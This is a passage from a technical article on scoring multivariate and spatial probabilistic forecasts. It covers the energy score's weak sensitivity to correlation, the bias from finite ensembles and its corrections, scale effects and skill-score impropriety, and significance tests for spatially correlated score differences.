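These figures are for errors that the log score only just detects. When Marcotte and colleagues increased the missing correlation, using 16 variables and 4,096 draws, the power of every score except the CRPS approached 100%. The Dawid–Sebastiani and variogram scores were clearly more reliable than the energy score when the missing correlation was 0.4 or less. The choice between the energy score and the variogram score therefore matters most when the dependence error is moderate.

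They also tested larger errors on realistic data. They fitted a forecasting model to the output of a network of solar power plants, treated the fitted model as the truth, and altered its forecasts in known ways. The test used 9,864 variables, 30 observations and 100 draws. An operator relying on a forecast with all the correlations removed would have lost 2.3% of profit. The energy and variogram scores detected this error almost every time, while the CRPS had a power of 0.05. Adding a small constant to every value would have cost the operator 5.1% of profit. The CRPS detected this error almost every time, but the energy score had a power below 0.2 and the variogram score 0.05.

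Removing the correlations was much harder to detect on a data set of air pollution readings, where the energy score had a power of 0.34 and the variogram score 0.30. The log score had a power of practically 1 in all of these tests. The figures for the other scores are somewhat too high because the experiment reused the same draws as observations and as forecasts.

### The energy score's weak response to correlation

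The energy score, the kernel score based on the distance between two vectors, is strictly proper. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, calculated how much this score worsens when a normal forecast has the right means and variances but ignores the correlation. In the extreme case of a true correlation of 1, the score rises by 7.4% for two locations and by less than 15% for any number of locations. At a more typical correlation of 0.8, it rises by less than 4% for two locations, and forecasting a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.8 raises it by less than 2%. They concluded that the energy score may hardly be able to distinguish forecasts with different dependence.

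In the two-location example, the expected energy score is 0.843 for the correct forecast. It is 3% higher (0.868) for the independent forecast, 8% higher for the narrow one, 16% higher for the wide one and 45% higher for the shifted one.

Another form of the energy score explains its weak response. According to *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025), the score equals, up to a constant factor, the average CRPS over all one-dimensional projections of the forecast and the observation. With two locations, the projections include each single location, the sum of the two values and their difference. The independent forecast's CRPS is 23% higher than the correct forecast's for the difference, 2% higher for the sum and the same for each location. The difference also has the smallest spread, so its CRPS is small and adds little to the average.

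Ziel and Berk accept these percentages but reject the conclusion, because detection depends on the size of the increase relative to its random variation. The two-location example supports their argument. Ignoring the correlation raises the log score by 22% and the variogram score by 136%, but the difference reaches two standard errors after about 10 independent pairs for the log score and 12 for the variogram score.

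They repeated Pinson and Tastu's experiment with 512 observations and 16,384 draws per forecast, and added the Diebold–Mariano statistic, which is the average difference between two forecasts' scores divided by its standard error. When the true correlation was 0, they found which forecast correlations gave a statistic of about 4 or more:

| Score | Forecast correlations with a statistic of about 4 or more |
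|---|---|
| Dawid–Sebastiani score | −0.4 and below, 0.4 and above |
| Energy score | −0.5 and below, 0.4 and above |
| Variogram score, order 1 | −0.5 and below, 0.6 and above |

The energy score was almost as good as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, even though the data were normal. The variogram score did better when the true correlation was high.

Ziel and Berk also simulated an outcome with three standard normal components, adding a peak of size 5 to one of them at random. A storm that will hit exactly one of three villages would produce data like this. They compared the true model with seven wrong ones. One had the right mean and covariance but a normal shape, so the Dawid–Sebastiani score could not distinguish it from the true model. Another placed peaks independently, so about 30% of its draws had no peak and 4% had three. Its marginal distributions were right, so the CRPS could not detect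 it. With 32 observations, the energy score identified all seven wrong models, with average statistics between about 4 and 14, but the variogram score did not identify all of them.

So a small percentage change is not in itself a reason to avoid the energy score. But Ziel and Berk tested at most nine components, mostly with thousands of draws, and Marcotte and colleagues found little power to detect missing correlation beyond 16 variables.

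Real models also differ in their marginal distributions, so a model with slightly better means can get a better energy score even if its dependence is badly wrong. In the two-location example, a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation at both locations raises the expected energy score as much as ignoring a correlation of 0.8 does. Ignoring the correlation worsens the log score about 15 times as much as that bias does.

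### Measuring how much of a score comes from dependence

Howard and Barnes used the station-by-station shuffling of their sea-level forecasts as a check for this problem. They convert each score to a skill score against random draws from the historical record, then subtract the skill of the shuffled forecast from that of the original:

$$\Delta=\text{skill(original)}-\text{skill(shuffled)} .$$

A large $\Delta$ means the score depends heavily on the joint structure of the forecast. Also shuffling the historical draws shows how much of $\Delta$ a forecast would get just from reproducing the usual correlations between stations.

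The model beat the historical draws on the energy score at lead times of 2 and 4 weeks, and was slightly but not significantly worse at 8 and 12 weeks. The model's $\Delta$ on this score was small and barely larger than that of the historical draws. Its $\Delta$ on the variogram score was much larger than that of the historical draws at every lead time, even though its overall skill on that score was negative. An analyst with only the CRPS and the energy score would have seen a useful forecast at short lead times and no sign of a problem in the relationships between stations.

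To test whether a lack of training data was the cause, Howard and Barnes used Lorenz-96, a simplified 40-equation model of the atmosphere. They trained similar models on the equivalent of 0.7 to 170 years of data. At a lead time of 5 days, variogram skill was below CRPS skill for every amount of data they tried. They then compared three kinds of ensemble at the same lead time. Variogram skill was 91% of CRPS skill for an ensemble that ran the true equations and had the same average spread as the generative model, 75% for the generative model, and 42% to 58% for a learned model that gives a single forecast for each starting point. Errors in the spread can distort both these ratios and the shuffling test. The table applies the test to three forecasts from the two-location example, all of which have the right correlation before shuffling.

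| Forecast | Variogram score, original | Variogram score, shuffled | Energy score, original | Energy score, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.077 | 0.182 | 0.843 | 0.868 |
| narrow | 0.114 | 0.079 | 0.911 | 0.918 |
| wide | 0.150 | 0.608 | 0.980 | 1.026 |

Shuffling improves the narrow forecast's variogram score, even though it destroys a correct correlation. The narrow forecast's differences between locations are too small, and removing the correlation happens to bring them close to the right size. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a harmful dependence. For the wide forecast, shuffling has more than four times the effect it has on the correct one, although both have the same correlation. It is therefore safer to correct the spread at each location first, using earlier data, and then shuffle. The energy score gets worse in all three cases, but by less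 than 5%.

### Matching errors to scores

The table below shows how each score responds to common forecast errors. It assumes a 95% interval score, a joint log score and a variogram score of order 0.5. The entries give typical responses because errors that occur together can offset each other, and *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* describes the exact effect of different errors on the multivariate scores as an open question.

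| Error | Interval score | Joint log score | Variogram score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias everywhere | Yes, with misses mostly on one side | Yes, but less if locations are strongly correlated | No | Yes, strongly |
| Bias that differs between locations | Yes | Yes, very strongly if locations are correlated | Only if the bias is large | Yes |
| Spread too small | Yes, strongly | Yes, strongly | Yes, unless too little correlation offsets it | Moderately |
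| Spread too large | Yes | Yes, but less than for spread too small | Yes, unless too much correlation offsets it | Moderately |
| Wrong tails or skewness | Only if the interval's endpoints change | Yes, but outliers can dominate | Barely | Barely |
| Too little correlation | No | Yes | Yes, mainly for nearby locations | Weakly |
| Too much correlation | No | Yes, strongly | Yes, mainly for nearby locations | Weakly |

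## Estimating the scores from simulated draws

Most of the scores worked out so far came from exact formulas for a normal distribution. When a model supplies only draws, either simulated maps or plausible parameter values, the analyst has to estimate each score from $M$ draws. Simulated maps of noisy readings must include the measurement noise.

A forecast estimated from few draws is noisy and scores worse on average than the forecast itself. Comparing a 10-draw ensemble with a 1,000-draw one therefore favours the second. The analyst should use the same number of draws for every model or correct for the difference.

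The formulas below assume independent draws. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common way to fit Bayesian models, produces draws that each resemble the one before, so 10,000 of them may carry only as much information as a few hundred independent draws. In that case, $M$ is the equivalent number of independent draws, called the effective sample size.

### Interval endpoints from sorted draws

To get a 95% interval at one location, the analyst sorts the $M$ simulated values and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Few draws fall that far out. On average, a fraction $k/(M+1)$ of the distribution lies below the $k$-th smallest of $M$ independent draws. With 20 draws, an average of 4.8% lies below the smallest, and the full range of the draws contains only 90.5% of outcomes. It takes 39 draws for the average below the smallest to fall to 2.5%. With 50 draws, the 2.5% quantile is estimated from the two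 smallest values, which have on average 2.0% and 3.9% of the distribution below them.

The default quantile rule in R and NumPy makes this worse, because it places the 2.5% quantile at position $1+0.025(M-1)$ in the sorted list, too close to the median. For a normal forecast that is exactly right, the resulting "95%" intervals contain about 87% of outcomes with 20 draws, 91% with 50 and 93% with 100. An analyst could mistake this for an overconfident forecast. Placing the quantile at position $0.025(M+1)$ brings the average coverage close to 95% with at least 39 draws.

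Even with the right average coverage, the endpoints vary from one set of draws to the next. If $f$ is the forecast density at the true endpoint, the variance of the estimated endpoint is about

$$\frac{\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)}{M f^2}.$$

The density is low in the tails, so the variance is large there. For a standard normal forecast and 50 draws, the standard deviation of the 97.5% quantile is 0.38, around a true value of 1.96. If the forecast is correct, this variation raises the expected interval score by about

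$$\frac{1-\alpha/2}{M f},$$

which is $16.7/M$ at the 95% level and $2.4/M$ at the 50% level. In the two-location example, the correct forecast's 95% score rises from 4.68 to about 5.0 with 50 draws. With 20 draws and the full range as the interval, it is 5.47, about the same as for a normal forecast with a standard deviation 25% too small.

Keeping the increase below 1% at the 95% level takes about 360 draws. An analyst with a 50-member ensemble can score the 50% interval instead, or can estimate the 95% endpoints as the mean of the draws plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations, which cuts the increase from $16.7/M$ to about $6.8/M$. The second option assumes a normal distribution, so for a skewed quantity such as rainfall the endpoints stay wrong however large $M$ is.

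### Averaging the density over parameter draws

For a Bayesian spatial model, the kriging formulas give the multivariate normal density $f(\mathbf y\mid\theta_m)$ of the held-out readings for each draw $\theta_m$ of the mean, the covariance parameters and the noise variance. The analyst averages these densities over the $M$ draws and then takes the logarithm. Because each density is exact under the data model, the only error comes from the limited number of parameter draws. If the standard deviation of the densities is $\kappa$ times their mean, the score has a standard error of about $\kappa/\sqrt M$ and is too high by about $\kappa^2/(2M)$ on average.

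With hundreds of locations, the densities can be too small for a computer to represent. The remedy is to work with the log densities $\ell_m$ and take out the largest, $\ell_{\max}$, before exponentiating:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LogS}}=\log M-\ell_{\max}-\log\sum_{m=1}^M e^{\ell_m-\ell_{\max}} .$$

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*, compared this method with alternatives that use only simulated values of the quantity itself. They simulated dependent draws from a Student t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom and measured how far each estimate's expected score lay above that of the true distribution. Over 1,000 repetitions, 50 parameter draws gave a better median result on the log score than a kernel density estimate (described below) from 20,000 simulated values. On the CRPS, about 150 parameter draws were enough. In forecasts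 of US economic growth for 74 quarters, averaging over parameters also gave the scores that varied least across 16 parallel runs of the sampler.

These tests involved one quantity at a time, and Krüger and colleagues expect the same method to run into numerical difficulties in many dimensions. One difficulty arises when the software samples the field as well as its parameters, and the analyst averages the density of the readings given each sampled field, which is a product of noise densities. The average is still correct in principle, but hardly any sampled field comes close to the readings at every location at once. If the locations are independent and the field and the noise both have variance 1, the number of draws needed to bring the standard error of the estimated density down to the size of the density itself grows by a factor of about 1.6 with each location, and reaches about 14,000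 at 20 locations. The kriging formulas avoid this because they average over the field exactly.

### A normal approximation when only maps are available

A weather ensemble has no parameter draws, but the analyst can fit a multivariate normal distribution to the $M$ maps, using their mean $\bar{\mathbf x}$ and sample covariance $\mathbf S$, and compute its log score. This score is equivalent to the Dawid–Sebastiani score (see the section on the log score), so it evaluates only means and covariances.

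Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, calculated how much using a limited number of draws raises the expected score. If the draws and the observation come from the same normal distribution over $d$ locations, the increase over the exact distribution's expected score is about $d(d+3)/(4M)$ when $M$ is large. The increase does not depend on the covariance and is finite only if $M>d+2$. For two locations and 10 draws, the exact increase is 0.47, nearly as large as the score difference of 0.51 between the correct and independent forecasts in the two-location example.

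The excess also differs between forecasts, because estimating the covariance multiplies the squared-distance term by $(M-1)/(M-d-2)$ on average, which penalizes sharp forecasts more than vague ones. In the two-location example, the independent forecast scores better than the wide one, 2.84 against 2.96, when the analyst knows both densities exactly. With 10 draws, the wide forecast scores better, 3.06 against 3.31. With 20 locations and 50 draws, a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing standard deviations 32% too large.

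Leutbecher and Baran remove the bias with a corrected score:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{LogS}^{\text{fair}}={}&\tfrac d2\log2\pi+\tfrac12\log\det\mathbf S+\frac{M-d-2}{2(M-1)}(\mathbf y-\bar{\mathbf x})^\top\mathbf S^{-1}(\mathbf y-\bar{\mathbf x})\\&-\tfrac12\Big[\sum_{i=1}^d\psi\big(\tfrac{M-i}{2}\big)-d\log\tfrac{M-1}{2}+\tfrac dM\Big],\end{aligned}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. Its expected value equals the score of the distribution that produced the draws, provided that distribution is normal. Meteorologists call such scores *fair*.

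Real weather forecasts are only roughly normal, so Leutbecher and Baran tested the correction on 100-member forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts from autumn 2023, with vectors of up to 12 quantities. As the ensemble grew from 8 to 100 members, the uncorrected scores fell considerably, while the corrected scores stayed very close together. For a single quantity, *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) shows that the correction also makes the score less variable, to a first approximation.

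### Why kernel density estimation fails in many dimensions

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption of normality. It places a small bell curve of width $h$ on each draw and averages the curves. A smaller $h$ follows the draws more closely but leaves gaps between them. The usual rule for data with standard deviation 1 is

$$h=\left(\frac{4}{(d+2)M}\right)^{1/(d+4)} .$$

The bell curves add their own variance $h^2$ to the forecast. With 1,000 draws at a single location, $h$ is 0.27, and the estimated distribution is on average 3.5% too wide. With the same number of draws at 100 independent locations, $h$ is 0.91, and the distribution is 35% too wide at every location. Reducing $h$ to 0.27 would take around $10^{58}$ draws, because any feasible number of draws leaves a 100-dimensional space almost entirely empty.

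The method is also fragile at a single location when the observation falls outside the range of the draws, as Jordan and colleagues point out. Suppose a forecaster supplies 50 draws from a standard normal distribution, the largest of them 2.25, and the observation is 5. The exact log score is 13.4. The kernel estimate is about 20 with the usual width and about 68 with half that width, so the score depends mostly on the analyst's choice of $h$. Krüger and colleagues proved that the kernel estimate converges to the right log score only under strict conditions that are hard to check in practice.

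### The bias of the variogram score

For one pair of locations, let $T=|X_i-X_j|^p$ again be the transformed difference under the forecast, with mean $m_F$ and variance $v_F$, and let $t$ be its observed value. The plain estimate replaces $m_F$ with the average $\bar T$ over the $M$ draws. This average has mean $m_F$ and variance $v_F/M$, so for a fixed observation

$$\mathbb E\big[(t-\bar T)^2\big]=(t-m_F)^2+\frac{v_F}{M}.$$

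The plain average therefore inflates the expected score by $v_F/M$. The table shows this effect in the two-location example at order 0.5 with 10 draws.

| Forecast | $v_F$ | Exact expected score | Inflation with 10 draws | Expected score with 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.085 |
| independent | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.017 | 0.199 |
| narrow | 0.039 | 0.114 | 0.004 | 0.118 |
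| wide | 0.154 | 0.150 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| shifted | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.008 | 0.085 |

The ranking does not change here because the forecasts differ a lot. The inflation is larger for forecasts with larger differences between locations, so it favors smoother forecasts. With 10 draws, the forecast with the best expected score has differences that are 3.5% too small at order 0.5 and 9% too small at order 2.

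Unequal numbers of draws are a bigger problem, because they can give the wrong forecast a better score than the correct one. In the length-scale example from the section on choosing pairs, the expected score for locations 10 km apart was 0.005 higher for a forecast with a length-scale of 5 km than for the correct forecast, which had a length-scale of 10 km. If the correct forecast has 10 draws and the wrong one has 1,000, the correct one scores 0.151 on such a pair and the wrong one 0.142.

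Estimating the CRPS or the energy score from $M$ draws also inflates it. *Ensemble forecasts*, a page in the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, gives the inflation for any kernel score as $1/(2M)$ times the expected distance between two draws. For a correct forecast this is $1/M$ of the expected score, or 10% with 10 draws and 2% with 50. The number of draws also affects how well the energy score distinguishes between forecasts. In Ziel and Berk's simulations of an outcome with a randomly placed peak, 16 draws were far too few in most settings.

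### Two ways to remove the bias

The first correction estimates the inflation and subtracts it. Let $T_m$ be the transformed difference in draw $m$. The sample variance

$$\hat v=\frac1{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^M(T_m-\bar T)^2$$

has expected value $v_F$, so the corrected term for the pair,

$$(t-\bar T)^2-\frac{\hat v}{M},$$

has expected value $(t-m_F)^2$. Multiplying out shows that it equals the average of $(t-T_m)(t-T_k)$ over all pairs of different draws, which is the fair variogram score in the scoringrules documentation. A single term can be negative. That is harmless, because the analyst averages over many terms.

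The second correction uses two independent batches of draws with averages $\bar T_1$ and $\bar T_2$, and multiplies their errors:

$$\mathbb E\big[(t-\bar T_1)(t-\bar T_2)\big]=(t-m_F)(t-m_F)=(t-m_F)^2 .$$

The expectation of the product is the product of the expectations because the batches are independent. With the same total number of draws, this version is slightly noisier than the first, since it ignores products within a batch. It is better suited to Markov chain Monte Carlo. Neighbouring draws in a chain resemble each other, so $\hat v/M$ underestimates the inflation, but two chains run separately until they have converged still give independent averages.

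Both corrections assume that the forecaster produced the draws without seeing the observation. Using a fair score to train a model is riskier. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, point out that if all draws but one equal the observation, the fair CRPS does not constrain the remaining draw. The fair variogram score has the same problem, because every product then contains a zero. Lang and colleagues trained with a mixture of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

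In *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds*, Yi and Seo (2026) provide a test of how much the correction matters in practice. Their machine-learned model, CLARA, forecasts five weather variables jointly at each of 96 Korean stations, 1 to 48 hours ahead. Using the variogram score of order 0.5 and 1,000 draws, they compared its learned correlations with zero correlation and with a fixed correlation matrix, keeping the marginals the same. They then replaced the squared average of the draws with the product of the averages from two independent batches, which removes the same bias.

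The percentage differences between the forecasts changed by less than 0.062 points. Only one changed sign. At 1 hour, the fixed matrix went from 0.006% worse than the learned correlations to 0.0007% better, and both differences are small enough to count as ties. The formula predicts roughly this, because with 1,000 draws the inflation for a correct forecast is 0.1% of the score and much of it cancels in a comparison. With 10 draws the inflation would be 10%. The ten pairs in this study are pairs of variables at one station, not pairs of locations. Because CLARA's forecasts are normal distributions, the closed formula for $\mathbb E|D|^p$ would have given the expected values without any draws.

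### Computing cost

The table gives approximate operation counts for one vector of $d$ held-out locations. The last row leaves out the operations needed to condition on the fitting data.

| Method | Growth | 100 locations, 1,000 draws | 10,000 locations, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval score or CRPS, by sorting | $dM\log M$ | 1 million | 100 million |
| Variogram score, all pairs of locations | $d^2M/2$ | 5 million | 50 billion |
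| Energy score, all pairs of draws | $dM^2/2$ | 50 million | 5 billion |
| Joint log score, fitted normal | $d^2M/2+d^3/3$ | 5 million | impossible: too few draws |
| Joint log score, parameter draws | $Md^3/3$ | 330 million | 330 trillion |

Averaging over parameter draws takes the most computation but needs the fewest draws. Krüger and colleagues advise thinning a chain (keeping only every tenth or hundredth draw, for example) only when the analyst wants a small sample and will average over parameters, as with a joint log score at many locations. For very large $d$, the Vecchia approximations described earlier reduce the computation from cubic to linear in $d$.

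The variogram score is slow to compute mainly because it uses so many pairs of locations, and scoring only neighbours greatly reduces their number. Lang and colleagues connect each grid point to its 16 nearest neighbours, which for 10,000 locations would mean 160,000 differences per draw instead of 50 million. If the analyst wants all pairs, memory can become the limit before computing time does. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) processes pairs in groups of 4,096 to save memory, which leaves the score unchanged. In its variance form, the correction takes a number of steps proportional to $M$ per pair of locations, compared with $M^2/2$ for the equivalent formula that sums over all pairs of draws.

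The energy score has a similar shortcut. Yi and Seo match each draw in one batch with one draw in the other, which takes $M$ distance calculations instead of one for every pair of draws but gives a noisier estimate.

### Software

For the interval score, the Python package scores has included *interval_score*, which takes a central interval, and *quantile_interval_score* since version 1.3.0, according to its *Release Notes* (2024). The analyst still has to compute the quantiles, so the rule used to estimate them from the draws matters.

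The R package scoringRules computes the log score of a single quantity for many standard distributions, including mixtures of normals. Averaging over parameter draws gives such a mixture at one location when the model is normal given its parameters. For plain simulated values, the package uses kernel density estimation, which has the weaknesses described above. Python's scoringrules includes the logarithmic and Dawid–Sebastiani scores. A joint log score over many locations can be computed in a few lines of code by combining the Cholesky formula for each parameter draw with the averaging formula above.

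The R function *vs_sample*, described in the manual page *Multivariate Scoring Rules for Simulated Forecast Distributions*, computes the variogram score. It uses order 0.5 by default and accepts a matrix of pair weights, but it has no option to correct for the number of draws. The Python function *vs_ensemble* in scoringrules also uses the plain average by default. Its default order is now 0.5, but the older page *Variogram Score* gives 1, so a script that does not set the order can return different scores after an update. In either language, the analyst can correct the score by multiplying $\hat v/M$ for each pair by the pair's weight and subtracting the sum over all pairs, counting each pair twice if the function does.

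## Averaging over locations and testing score differences

After scoring every held-out location, an analyst has to combine the scores into one number per model and decide whether a difference between models could be due to chance. Spatial data complicate both steps because some locations are much harder to predict than others and scores at neighbouring locations tend to be correlated.

### Uncertain locations dominate the average

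If a forecast is normal and correct, its expected 95% interval score at a location is 4.68 times the standard deviation there. If 90 of 100 held-out locations lie near instruments and have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the other 10 are isolated and have a standard deviation of 1, the isolated locations contribute 53% of the total expected score.

A model that halves the correct standard deviation at all 90 well-predicted locations raises the total interval score by 38. A model that makes this mistake only at the 10 isolated locations raises it by 42, so it ranks worse. Under the log score, the increases are 73 and 8, so the ranking reverses.

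The CRPS behaves like the interval score, as does the variogram score of order 0.5, in which pairs of locations whose values typically differ a lot count most. For example, Bolin and Wallin analysed pedestrian counts from 227 street segments in Stockholm and found that removing the 20 or so streets with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS.

They call a score *locally scale invariant* if a small error costs the same everywhere, provided the error is proportional to the local standard deviation. Let the true mean and standard deviation be $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and let the forecast have mean $\mu+t\sigma r_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma(1+tr_2)$, where $t$ is small. For normal distributions, the increase in the expected score is approximately

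$$\text{log score: } t^2\Big(\tfrac12r_1^2+r_2^2\Big),\qquad \text{CRPS: } \frac{\sigma t^2}{\sqrt\pi}\Big(\tfrac12r_1^2+\tfrac14r_2^2\Big).$$

Only the second expression contains $\sigma$, so the log score is locally scale invariant and the CRPS is not. For squared error, the increase is proportional to $\sigma^2$. Bolin and Wallin allow the score of a correct forecast to depend on its standard deviation, since a score that did not would ignore sharpness.

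### The scaled CRPS

They also give a way to remove the dependence on scale from any proper score $S$ that is always positive. Let $S(F,F)$ be the score that a forecaster expects if the forecast $F$ is true. With lower scores better, the new score is

$$\frac{S(F,y)}{S(F,F)}+\log S(F,F).$$

The first term measures the forecast error relative to the forecast's uncertainty, and the second penalizes that uncertainty. To see that the new score is proper, write $a=S(F,F)$ and $b=S(G,G)$, where $G$ is the true distribution. Because $S$ is proper, the expected new score of $F$ is at least $b/a+\log a$. This bound is lowest at $a=b$, where it equals $1+\log b$, the expected new score of $G$.

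Applied to the CRPS, the recipe gives the scaled CRPS, apart from a constant and a factor of 2:

$$\mathrm{SCRPS}(F,y)=\frac{\mathbb E|X-y|}{\mathbb E|X-X'|}+\tfrac12\log\mathbb E|X-X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The ordinary CRPS uses the same two expectations, so an analyst can estimate the scaled version from the same draws. The recipe also works for the interval score, but calculating $S(F,F)$ then requires the whole forecast distribution and not just the two endpoints.

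The table gives the increase in the expected score when a normal forecast has the right mean but half the correct standard deviation.

| Score | True standard deviation 0.1 | True standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval score | 0.42 | 4.20 |
| 95% interval score, rescaled | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| CRPS | 0.0046 | 0.046 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Log score | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The scaled CRPS also resembles the log score in penalising overconfidence more than vagueness. At either location in the two-location example, its expected value is 1.06 for the correct forecast, 1.20 for the wide one and 1.30 for both the narrow and the shifted ones. The ordinary CRPS instead ranks the narrow forecast ahead of the wide one.

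One drawback of the scaled CRPS is that the forecast must have some spread. The CRPS can compare a probabilistic forecast with a single-number forecast, but the scaled version would divide by zero for the latter. The same happens when every member of an ensemble forecasts a dry day. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant inside the logarithm and adjusting the rest of the formula to keep the score proper, but the result then depends on the constant.

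### Outliers and the scale of the forecast

Bolin and Wallin call a score *robust* if it stays bounded however extreme the observation is. The log score of a normal forecast, the CRPS and the scaled CRPS are not robust. If a faulty instrument reads 5 units away from a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reading adds about 1,250 to the log score, 44 to the scaled CRPS and 5 to the CRPS. The log score and the scaled CRPS measure errors relative to the forecast standard deviation, so the same faulty reading affects them more where that standard deviation is small.

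To limit the damage, they cap the distance $|x-x'|$ at a constant $c$ in either version of the CRPS. The cap has to be the same everywhere because the true local standard deviation is unknown. It therefore limits the effect of errors that are large in the units of the data, but not of errors that are large only relative to a small standard deviation. Capping the scaled CRPS also removes its local scale invariance.

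Bolin and Wallin tested these scores on simulated Gaussian fields with 100 or 200 randomly placed observations. Using leave-one-out forecasts, they counted how often each score was better for the true correlation range than for a wrong one. This happened more often with the log score and the scaled CRPS than with the CRPS. When they added a large random error to one observation in each simulation, every score favored the wrong range more often, but the increase was smaller for the capped versions. They consider the capped scaled CRPS a good choice for such data if outliers are possible.

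### Standardising first, and skill scores

A simpler way to balance the locations is to divide the forecast and the observation at each one by a fixed number, such as the standard deviation of past readings there, and the score stays proper. This balances the scores of plains and mountains, but not those of isolated and well-covered locations, because past variability does not reflect the distance to the nearest instrument.

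Dividing the interval score by the forecast's own standard deviation would be a mistake, because a forecaster could then gain by exaggerating the uncertainty. In the two-location example, the correct forecast's expected score would stay at 4.68, while the wide forecast's would fall from 7.84 to 3.92.

Skill scores divide by the score of a reference forecast, usually the historical distribution. Meteorologists introduced them to compare forecasts for places and seasons that differ in predictability. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The reference's score depends on the outcome, so dividing by it gives some outcomes more weight than others.

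For example, suppose a city exceeds its ozone limit on 30% of days, and a forecaster believes that today's probability is 50%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. A reference forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the city exceeds the limit and 0.09 if it does not. Dividing the forecaster's score by the reference score makes squared errors on clean days count more than five times as much as those on days over the limit, so the forecaster maximizes expected skill by stating 16%.

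If the forecaster averages the scores of 10 such days before dividing, the best probability to state is 46%, and with 100 independent days it is 49.7%. This agrees with a result Gneiting and Raftery credit to Allan Murphy (1973), that the Brier skill score becomes proper as the number of independent forecasts grows. So the analyst should average each model's scores over all locations and times before taking the ratio. Averaging separate ratios for each location and day keeps the distortion no matter how much data there is.

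Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, define skill as a ratio of expected scores, which always ranks forecasts in the same order as the expected scores. They exclude the log score because a perfect density forecast has no finite log score, so the ratio has no meaningful zero.

### Paired differences

To compare models A and B, the analyst calculates the difference $d_i$ between their scores at each held-out location and averages the differences. If they are independent, the standard error of the average $\bar d$, as Lindgren gives it, is

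$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^n(d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Pairing the scores can greatly reduce the standard error of their average difference. Suppose the truth is standard normal, model A is correct, and model B has a standard deviation of 1.2. B's expected log score is 0.030 higher. With 100 independent observations, the paired standard error is 0.022. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated samples would give a standard error of 0.086, and the difference would seem far too small to detect.

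Checking whether the models' separate confidence intervals overlap is also too strict a test for a difference. CAWCR's *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better*, a page of advice on forecast verification, shows this for two averages with equal standard errors. Their separate 95% intervals overlap until the averages are 3.92 standard errors apart, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are more than 2.77 standard errors apart. Positive correlation between the models' scores lowers that second threshold further.

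Infinite log scores make the differences undefined. *Approximate Bayesian inference for analysis of spatio-temporal flood frequency data* (2019) treated probabilities below $2^{-50}$ as zero and removed the infinite scores that resulted. An analyst who does this should report how many scores they removed for each model, because those scores come from the model's worst failures.

### The effective number of locations

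Nearby locations have similar score differences. If any two differences have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ of them contain as much information about the average as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 100 locations and $\rho=0.2$, this is $100/20.8=4.8$. With 1,000 locations it is 4.98, and no number of locations can raise it above 5.

The simple standard error is then about five times too small. If the two models were equally good, a test at the 5% level would give a significant result about 70% of the time.

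In a real field, the correlation between score differences fades with distance, and its strength depends on how the models differ. Suppose 100 held-out locations lie at random in a square 100 km wide, model A is correct, and its forecast errors at locations $h$ km apart have correlation $e^{-h/10}$. If model B has a small constant bias, the difference in log scores is linear in A's error and has the same correlation, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 17. If B instead has the wrong standard deviation, the difference depends on the squared error, which has correlation $e^{-h/5}$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 42.

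The analyst therefore has to estimate the correlation from the score differences, not the field. The flood study did this using the variogram ranges of its log-score differences and got an effective spatial sample size of 50.

### A test for a single map

Hering and Genton published a test in 2011 that replaces the simple standard error with one that allows for spatial correlation. It treats the score differences as a field $D(s)$, and the null hypothesis is that the expected difference, averaged over the region, is zero. SpatialVx R Documentation's *Test for Equal Predictive Ability on Average Over a Regularly Gridded Space* divides the calculation into four steps:

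1. Calculate the score difference at every location.
2. Estimate the variogram of the differences, after subtracting any trend across the region.
3. Fit a smooth variogram model $\hat\gamma(h)$ and convert it to a covariance, $\hat C(h)=\hat\gamma(\infty)-\hat\gamma(h)$.
4. Divide the average difference by its standard error and compare the result with a standard normal distribution.

The squared standard error is the average covariance over all pairs of locations, including each location paired with itself:

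$$\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\bar D)=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n\hat C(h_{ij}).$$

In *The Spatial Prediction Comparison Test (SPCT)*, Gilleland (2013) applied the test to two rainfall forecasts. The average difference in absolute error was −0.21, with a 95% interval from −8.12 to 7.69, so the difference was not statistically significant. The test works with any score calculated location by location. It assumes that the average difference is roughly normal but makes no assumption about the distribution of the field. Gilleland notes that a well-fitting variogram is not always available. The SpatialVx function fits only an exponential variogram without a noise term, so noisy score differences need another model.

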